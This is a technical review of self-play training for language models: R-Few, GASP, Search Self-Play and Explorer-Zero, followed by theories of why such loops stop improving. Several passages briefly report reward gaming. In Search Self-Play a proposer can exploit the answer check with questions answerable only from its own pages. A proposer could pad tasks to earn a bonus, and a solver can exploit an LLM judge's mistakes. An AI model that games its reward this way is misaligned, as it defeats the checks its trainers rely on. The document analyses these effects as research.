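### Adding a few thousand human examples

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) add human examples to R-Zero and call the result R-Few. They draw the examples from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions with answers mined from the web, using either 1 percent of it (roughly 2,300 questions) or 5 percent (roughly 11,600).

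R-Few puts between zero and five human examples, chosen at random each time, in the proposer's prompt. The solver also trains on both the human questions and invented questions with majority-vote labels, with extra weight on the human ones. A filter keeps questions of either kind only if their pass rate is between 30 and 70 percent.

R-Few's human examples reduced task drift. In R-Zero, a measure of question variety based on two-word sequences fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It then rose, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. R-Few's questions became harder while staying about the same in length and variety.

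The effect on scores was smaller. These are averages over nine tests:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1 percent | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5 percent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger R-Few model scored higher than General-Reasoner using a twentieth as much human data, but General-Reasoner leads by 0.1 points if AMC, a small competition test, is excluded. The 4-billion-parameter R-Few model scored well below General-Reasoner.

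Yu, Liang and colleagues don't report results for a solver trained only on the same 2,300 or 11,600 human questions. Ordinary RLVR on those questions might produce much of the gain over R-Zero. The proposer's invented questions do seem to contribute, though, since removing the proposer's training lowered the mathematics average by 3.0 points and the general average by 1.5.

The choice of examples also gives some control over what the model learns. When the researchers drew them from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects.

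### Aiming at unsolved coding problems

R-Few's examples show the proposer what a reasonable question looks like. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) instead shows it coding problems that the solver can't solve, much as Self-Guided Self-Play does with theorems in Lean.

They started with 601 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Through repeated reinforcement-learning runs, they identified 146 that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never solved, even with 100 attempts at each saved stage of training. The released Absolute Zero model couldn't solve these either. They became the "goalposts" for a loop with three steps:

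1. The proposer sees a goalpost and writes an easier version. The gate accepts it if the solver's pass rate is between 30 and 70 percent.
2. The proposer sees only the easier version and writes a harder one. The gate accepts this if the pass rate is between 10 and 50 percent.
3. The solver trains on both new problems.

Each step has its own reward:

easier version: r = [4p(1 − p)]⁵

harder version: r = 10p((1 − p)/0.9)⁹

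The first reward is 1 when the solver's pass rate is 50 percent and 0.42 when it is 30 or 70 percent. The second is 1 at a pass rate of 10 percent, 0.69 at 20 percent and 0.03 at 50 percent, so it strongly favors problems the solver rarely solves. Pass rates outside the accepted ranges receive a reward of −0.5.

The test set consists of 216 later problems from LiveCodeBench:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@20 |
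|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.6 | 29.7 |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5 | 31.2 |
| GASP | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| Human-written problems | 18.9 | 33.1 |
| GASP and human-written problems | 19.9 | 34.5 |

GASP's lead over Absolute Zero at pass@20 amounts to five or six of the 216 problems. Jana and colleagues chose the best stage of each GASP run by its score on the same problems, which favors GASP. Absolute Zero's released model came from a single run that its developers had selected using several benchmarks. But GASP ran for only about 50 iterations and was still improving when the researchers' computing budget ran out.

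#### Progress on the goalposts

Across three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once, and GASP combined with human-written problems solved 10. The starting model, Absolute Zero and training on human-written problems alone solved none, because the researchers had chosen goalposts that all three failed to solve. The model often failed a goalpost at the check after it had solved it, so correct solutions probably remained very unlikely.

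A better comparison is between variants of the method. One that wrote only hard problems solved two goalposts, while one that wrote only medium-difficulty problems solved 11, as many as the full method. The progress on goalposts therefore seems to come from the medium-difficulty problems, although the full method did better on the test set.

When given goalposts, the proposer often copied the story instead of the idea behind it. For example, one goalpost is about the sweetness and saltiness of dishes for a character called Snuke. The proposer's easier version keeps Snuke and both tastes but drops the ordering of the dishes. When asked for a harder problem, the proposer often just added constraints, which Jana and colleagues consider a less informative kind of difficulty.

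The goalposts didn't prevent repetition either. GASP rejects any problem whose embedding is too similar to that of an earlier one. Without this filter, the problems became increasingly alike, and results differed much more between runs.

### Search Self-Play: checking that a question has an answer

A search engine gives the proposer access to far more text than fits in a prompt. It also lets the solver practise finding information, which a solver trained with SPICE never does. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses this approach to train search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps before they answer.

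The proposer starts with an answer, such as a person's name. It searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for facts about that person and combines them into a question. The solver then searches the same copy for the answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate.

This reward alone would favor questions whose expected answers are wrong, since the solver would always fail them. The gate therefore gives the solver the pages that the proposer found and has it answer without searching. If the solver can't produce the expected answer with these pages, the question isn't used for training.

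The proposer can still exploit this check. Suppose it has read five biographies and asks who was born earliest. The question is easy with those five pages but makes no sense to someone searching the whole of Wikipedia. Lu and colleagues therefore mix in unrelated pages, which may include somebody born earlier. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven question-answering tests, show how much the check matters:

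| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 |
| No check | 42.2 |
| Check with the proposer's pages only | 46.9 |
| Check with four unrelated pages added | 49.5 |
| Check with seven unrelated pages added | 45.3 |

Almost all of the gain disappears without the check. The benefit of unrelated pages is less certain, because adding seven was worse than adding none, and the researchers chose the best number using the same tests.

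Training only the solver raised the average to 44.2, far less than training both roles. The solver soon answered about 90 percent of the fixed proposer's questions correctly, and then its scores on outside tests began to fall. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, training the solver alone produced most of the gain.

The method also improved larger models, though by less. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score rose from 55.1 to 58.5, one of the few published self-play results for a model of that size. The score of Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter agent already trained on search questions, rose from 53.9 to 55.7.

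The starting answers come from public training sets, so people or earlier systems had already decided that these were sensible things to ask about, although Lu and colleagues describe the training as free of supervision. Another language model judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the expected one, so the reward doesn't come from a purely mechanical check.

*SearchMaster* (2026) objects that predefined answers prevent open-ended exploration and that a pass rate doesn't show whether a question needs a real search or just a shallow lookup. *Dr. Zero* (2026) reports that a search agent can match agents trained on human-written questions without using any such questions. The agent also outperformed versions of R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models to which Dr. Zero's developers had added search.

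### Explorer-Zero: breaking long tasks into parts

Some tasks end in a change to the world instead of an answer, such as moving an object or sending a payment. It is hard to tell from a description alone whether such a task is possible. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer therefore carries out each task before setting it, as Alice did in the early experiments on asymmetric self-play:

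1. The proposer explores a simulated environment and declares a task.
2. It performs the task and marks each part as it finishes. The system saves the state of the environment at each of these points and at the end.
3. The system resets the environment and gives the solver only a description of the task.
4. A program compares the states that the solver reaches with the saved ones.

The solver gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the proposer's, and otherwise the fraction of the task's parts it completed. Suppose all eight attempts at a three-part task fail, but four complete one part and four complete two. Their rewards are 1/3 and 2/3, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If only the final state counted, every advantage would be zero.

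The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts succeed, with small bonuses for marking more parts and using more kinds of action. The proposer could exploit the bonus for parts by adding pointless steps, but Liu, Belli and colleagues found that a larger share of its actions contributed to the final task with this bonus than without it.

They tested the method in ALFWorld, a household described in text, ScienceWorld, which simulates simple experiments, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. The first two used a 4-billion-parameter model, and the AppWorld results below are for a 30-billion-parameter one. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

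| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted to these tasks | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging, with a fixed proposer | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Explorer-Zero performed nearly as well as training on human-written tasks in AppWorld, but not in the other two environments. Combining the two methods gave the best results in all three, though the combined run included 200 steps of self-play before the human-written tasks, so the extra training may explain part of its advantage.

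Letting the proposer act in the environment made a large difference. When it wrote tasks from a description alone, and the solver's most common final state served as the answer key, the ScienceWorld score was 4.8, below its starting value. When the proposer performed its tasks, the score reached 24.7, and adding the parts raised it to 42.9. The last change affected both the tasks and the solver's reward, so the gain can't be credited to partial rewards alone. But the share of attempts that ended with no reward fell from 39 percent to about 22 percent.

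The method depends on software that can return to an earlier state and report exactly what has changed. The researchers also wrote rules for comparing states so that, for example, one apple counts as equivalent to another. A real bank account can't be reset after every attempt, so somebody would have to build a realistic copy before the method could be used there.

### What "zero data" leaves out

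The systems below differ in how well they fit the label "zero data", and most of them rely on something from outside besides questions with answers:

| System | Material from outside | What decides if an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | One trivial example program | Running the code |
| R-Zero | None beyond the prompts | The solver's majority vote |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | The answer that the proposer took from the document |
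| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 questions with answers | Known answers, or a vote for invented questions |
| GASP | 146 unsolved problems, selected from 601 | Running the code |
| Search Self-Play | Answers from public training sets, Wikipedia and a search tool | A language model that compares the solver's answer with the expected one |
| Explorer-Zero | Simulated environments and rules for comparing states | A match with a saved state |

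Because every system also starts from a pretrained model, "zero data" poorly describes how much human knowledge went into the final model. It is more useful as a claim about labour, because nobody had to write the training questions. How much labour this saves depends on what the loop needs instead, since web documents are plentiful but a simulated environment may take months to build.

The phrase also leaves out the labelled problems that researchers use to decide when to stop. Absolute Zero's developers and Jana and colleagues both used benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to report. When Liu, Jin and colleagues ran R-Zero for comparison, its performance declined after five iterations, so they reported its best result. Someone using such a loop in a subject without labelled tests couldn't choose that way, and might keep a model from after the decline.

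## Theories of why the loops stop improving

A good theory could help people without labelled tests tell when a self-play loop has stopped helping. Researchers have proposed that a loop runs out of things to learn, that it lacks information from outside, or that it reaches the limit of the knowledge encoded in its verifier. All three explanations predict a plateau, so observing a plateau doesn't show which is right.

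### Running out of structure to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that loops stall when they produce more data without more learnable information. They use a measure called epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026. Among all the programs P that a model of limited size and computing time could carry out, it selects the one that minimises

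|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the dataset, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The learnable information is the length of the best program. A million coin tosses contain almost none, because no program predicts them better than chance. One sentence repeated a million times also contains little, because a short program can reproduce it. Varied problems that share methods of solution contain more.

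Researchers can't find the best program directly, so Liu and colleagues estimate its length from how much a model's loss falls during training. They record the model's loss on each token before it trains on that token, subtract the fully trained model's loss on the same token, and add up the differences. If the loss averages 1.5 bits per token on the first pass and 1.2 after training, a dataset of 100,000 tokens contains about 30,000 bits of learnable information. Because a model trained for a long time also memorises details, they take the estimate from the pass through the data where the program's length plus the loss on held-out data is smallest.

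They applied this to nine iterations of Absolute Zero's algorithm with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Kind of problem | Solver's reward, first and last | Learnable information in each iteration, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30 → −0.15 | 76, 77, 459, 460, 77, 77, 462, 77, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.15 → 0.94 | 49, 49, 49, 163, 50, 178, 181, 183, 49 |
| Deduction | −0.04 → 0.32 | 146, 156, 149, 157, 45, 45, 152, 152, 160 |

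Liu and colleagues conclude that rewards can rise while learnable information only fluctuates. But their estimates of learnable information mostly jump between two levels and hardly change within either, which looks like an artefact of the estimation. If the best stopping point moves from one pass through the data to the next, the estimate could jump even though the problems are much the same. The paper also reports no outside test scores for these iterations, so we can't tell from this run whether progress depends on learnable information.

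One of their proposed remedies is to enlarge the solver as it improves. But in a separate experiment with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, learnable information rose with model size and then fell. They attribute the fall to memorisation, and acknowledge that their measure of learnable information is new and that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

### When each round resembles the last

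Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use the name "learnable information gain" for a different quantity. They train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the questions and answers from the previous round, then calculate

C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

where D_t is the text from round t and ℓ is the small model's average loss per token. C_t is zero if the new text is exactly as predictable as the old. If the small model matched the previous round's distribution perfectly, C_t would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy.

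The theory predicts that C_t will approach zero before accuracy peaks, and that further training will then do harm. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the MATH dataset for 15 rounds with each of six methods, including SPIN, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. With every method, C_t fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. It also fell below that threshold one round before the peak with Llama-3.1-8B and in a test on programming problems.

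For the simplest loop, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several stages. C_t reached zero at round 3:

| Round | Accuracy | pass@8 | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Training therefore kept changing the model long after the text had mostly stopped changing, and the model lost correct solutions as well as reliability. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the loss at large k wasn't statistically significant. The paper dates the decline to round 9, but accuracy had already dropped almost five points by round 8, so the warning came less than the claimed six rounds before the decline.

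C_t is more useful as a warning than as a measure of how much the model can still learn. A loop that alternated between the same algebra and geometry problems would keep C_t high without adding anything new, and a loop that produced increasingly random text might do the same. A model can also learn from more examples of a familiar kind, and accuracy kept rising for a few rounds after the warning.

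Stopping once C_t had stayed low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3 percent across the six methods, compared with 39.0 percent at round 15 and 47.0 percent when labelled validation problems were used to decide when to stop. This rule stopped the loops at rounds 4 to 8, so always stopping at round 6 might have worked about as well, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

The six methods peak at 43 to 50 percent accuracy, which is puzzling because the paper's main comparison gives the untrained model 68 percent on MATH problems. If these runs used stricter marking, part of the decline may come from how the model wrote its answers.

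### Losing variety in a closed loop

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers a loop in which each model learns to imitate a mixture of real data and its predecessor's output, where α is the share of real data. In the first version of the paper, Zenil argues that a loop with α = 0 must lose entropy, because a finite sample misses rare outputs and the next model can't recover them. If α instead shrinks toward zero, the model's errors accumulate and it drifts from the truth.

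A later revision narrows these claims and gives an exact result for a very simple model, which is just a list of probabilities q_i for the possible outputs. Each round draws N outputs and uses their frequencies as the new probabilities. Let V = 1 − Σq_i², the chance that two random outputs differ. On average,

V after the round = (1 − 1/N) × V before the round

With 100 samples per round, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains after 100 rounds.

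The revision also shows that the model can converge to the real distribution even if the share of real data shrinks toward zero. It does so when the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, provided that the number of samples grows fast enough to suppress noise. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains forever. The outcome depends on whether the sum of the shares grows without limit. The stronger claim, which Chen and colleagues repeat in their survey, is therefore false in this model.

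The diversity formula applies only if each model copies its predecessor's output without selecting anything and discards the earlier data. Self-play loops break the first condition, and this appears to matter. R-Zero's proposer writes 8,000 questions in each iteration, so four rounds of plain copying would remove only about 0.05 percent of the diversity. Mishra measured a far larger loss of variety in R-Zero's questions, so the proposer's reward is a more likely cause than sampling.

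The published runs are more consistent with the idea that keeping old data protects variety. Absolute Zero had trouble when its prompts used only recent problems as examples, and R-Diverse scored higher when it replayed old questions.

### Does a code executor count as outside data?

The first version of Zenil's paper counts only samples from the real distribution as outside grounding. By that definition, Absolute Zero has no outside grounding after pretraining (α = 0) and shouldn't have improved, but it did. The revision also counts code execution and proof checking, even if the model writes all the training text, because they can reject an answer however confident the model is.

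This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since α no longer measures how closed the loop is. Nobody knows how many real examples would provide as much grounding as a proof checker. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that practical systems needn't be completely closed, but that no one has established how much outside grounding they need.

Running a program doesn't add facts about the outside world, because the output follows from the program and its input. But the output can still teach a model something it couldn't have reliably worked out by itself. Zenil similarly distinguishes the information in data from the part that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

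The grounding also covers only what the software checks. In Bailey and colleagues' run without the guide, every accepted proof was valid, but the theorems still became convoluted. A code executor is therefore best treated as a source of outside data about answers. Outside data about which problems to choose has to come from something else, such as a list of target theorems.

### The verifier as a ceiling

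If a loop does have a verifier, its mistakes may limit what the model can learn. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study this in linear regression, where a model estimates the numbers θ* that relate inputs to outputs. The verifier has its own belief, θ_c, and accepts an example if the output is close enough to what θ_c predicts. Each round, the current model generates examples, the verifier filters them, and a new model fits those that remain. After k rounds,

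E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^(2(k−j)−1)/n_j

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k − 1.

- θ_k is the model's estimate after k rounds.
- ρ is a constant between 0 and 1.
- p is the number of values to estimate, and σ² is the variance of the noise.
- n_j sets how many accepted examples each direction of the input gets in a round.

The bound's first term shrinks every round, and its second goes to zero if the number of accepted examples grows without limit. The true value θ* doesn't appear in the bound, so the model converges to the verifier's estimate of θ*, whether or not that estimate is correct. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence without correcting the estimate.

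Suppose the true value is 2, the verifier believes it is 2.3, and the model starts at 1.2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's belief, and there is no noise, the estimates are:

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2.23 | 0.23 |
| Long run | 2.30 | 0.30 |

The model improves quickly, then overshoots the truth and gets worse, but it still ends closer to the truth than it started. With a worse verifier, it could end farther away. The theory therefore predicts early gains followed by a plateau or decline, unless the verifier is unbiased.

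#### Tests outside linear regression

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images, keeping the 10 percent that a separate network, the verifier, rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's FID score, where lower is better, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers led to earlier plateaus or to decline, as the theory predicts. In a second test, a 135-million-parameter language model improved at summarising news and then levelled off when the filter compared its summaries with human ones.

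*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that verification could determine whether synthetic data helped. Without verification, a model trained on 10 million synthetic arithmetic examples did worse than the model that generated them, even though the synthetic set was 50 times the size of the original training set.

*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that filtered self-training with the same amount of data in every round first improved a model and then made it worse, whereas increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier gains. The theorem only partly explains this, because its noise term levels off when the sample size is fixed. The decline must therefore have another cause, such as a biased filter.

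#### How well the theorem fits self-play

Reinforcement learning can do worse than converge to the verifier's belief, because the solver may learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with a language model as judge, the true score fell. This fits the decline predicted by Yi and colleagues' model, but exploitation, which the model doesn't include, could also have caused it.

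The theorem also requires a fixed verifier, but R-Zero's verifier changes between iterations. Shafayat and colleagues got more stable results with fixed labels, which is consistent with this condition.

Results in Lean are harder to explain with the theorem. Lean never accepts a false proof, so the theorem would predict continued improvement, yet the fitted curve for Self-Guided Self-Play levels off at 67 percent of the targets. The likely reason is that the theorem assumes every direction keeps supplying accepted examples, but a statement that the solver can't find a proof for supplies none, however good the checker is.

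### Where the remedies conflict

Yi and colleagues' result suggests making the verifier more accurate, since new problems won't correct the verifier's bias. Wang and colleagues recommend stopping when the text becomes repetitive, or adding outside problems. Liu and colleagues would also search for outside material, but they want the proposer, verifier and model size to keep pace with the solver. Zenil first recommended searching for short programs that could have generated the data, then put more weight on independent tests of any kind in the revised paper.

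The existing evidence doesn't settle why the loops stop improving. After their loop stalled, Wang and colleagues added outside questions and continued to label answers by majority vote. The mathematics average rose from 53.6 to 55.7, so the verifier wasn't the only limit, although the model also received more training. Vocabulary dropout raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score without outside questions, which suggests that variety can help wherever it comes from. Grounded rewards helped only slightly in Pu and colleagues' coding loop with a strict gate, but that loop had almost run out of new problems.

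A better experiment would start with a coding loop in which a frozen copy of the original model labels the answers by majority vote. This gives it a fixed but imperfect verifier with no information from outside. Once the loop had reached a plateau, the researchers would copy the solver several times and continue training each copy with one change, using equal compute and the same outside tests. The theories predict different gains over an unchanged copy:

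| Change at the plateau | If the loop lacks new text | If it lacks outside information | If the verifier is the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code to label the answers | Little gain | Gain | Gain |
| Add outside problems but keep the vote | Gain | Gain | No lasting gain |
| Make the proposer's own problems more varied | Gain | Little gain | No lasting gain |

Under Liu and colleagues' theory, any of these changes could produce a gain, so testing it would also require measuring epiplexity, or learnable information, in every copy. If accuracy kept rising in a copy whose epiplexity did not, that would be evidence against the theory.
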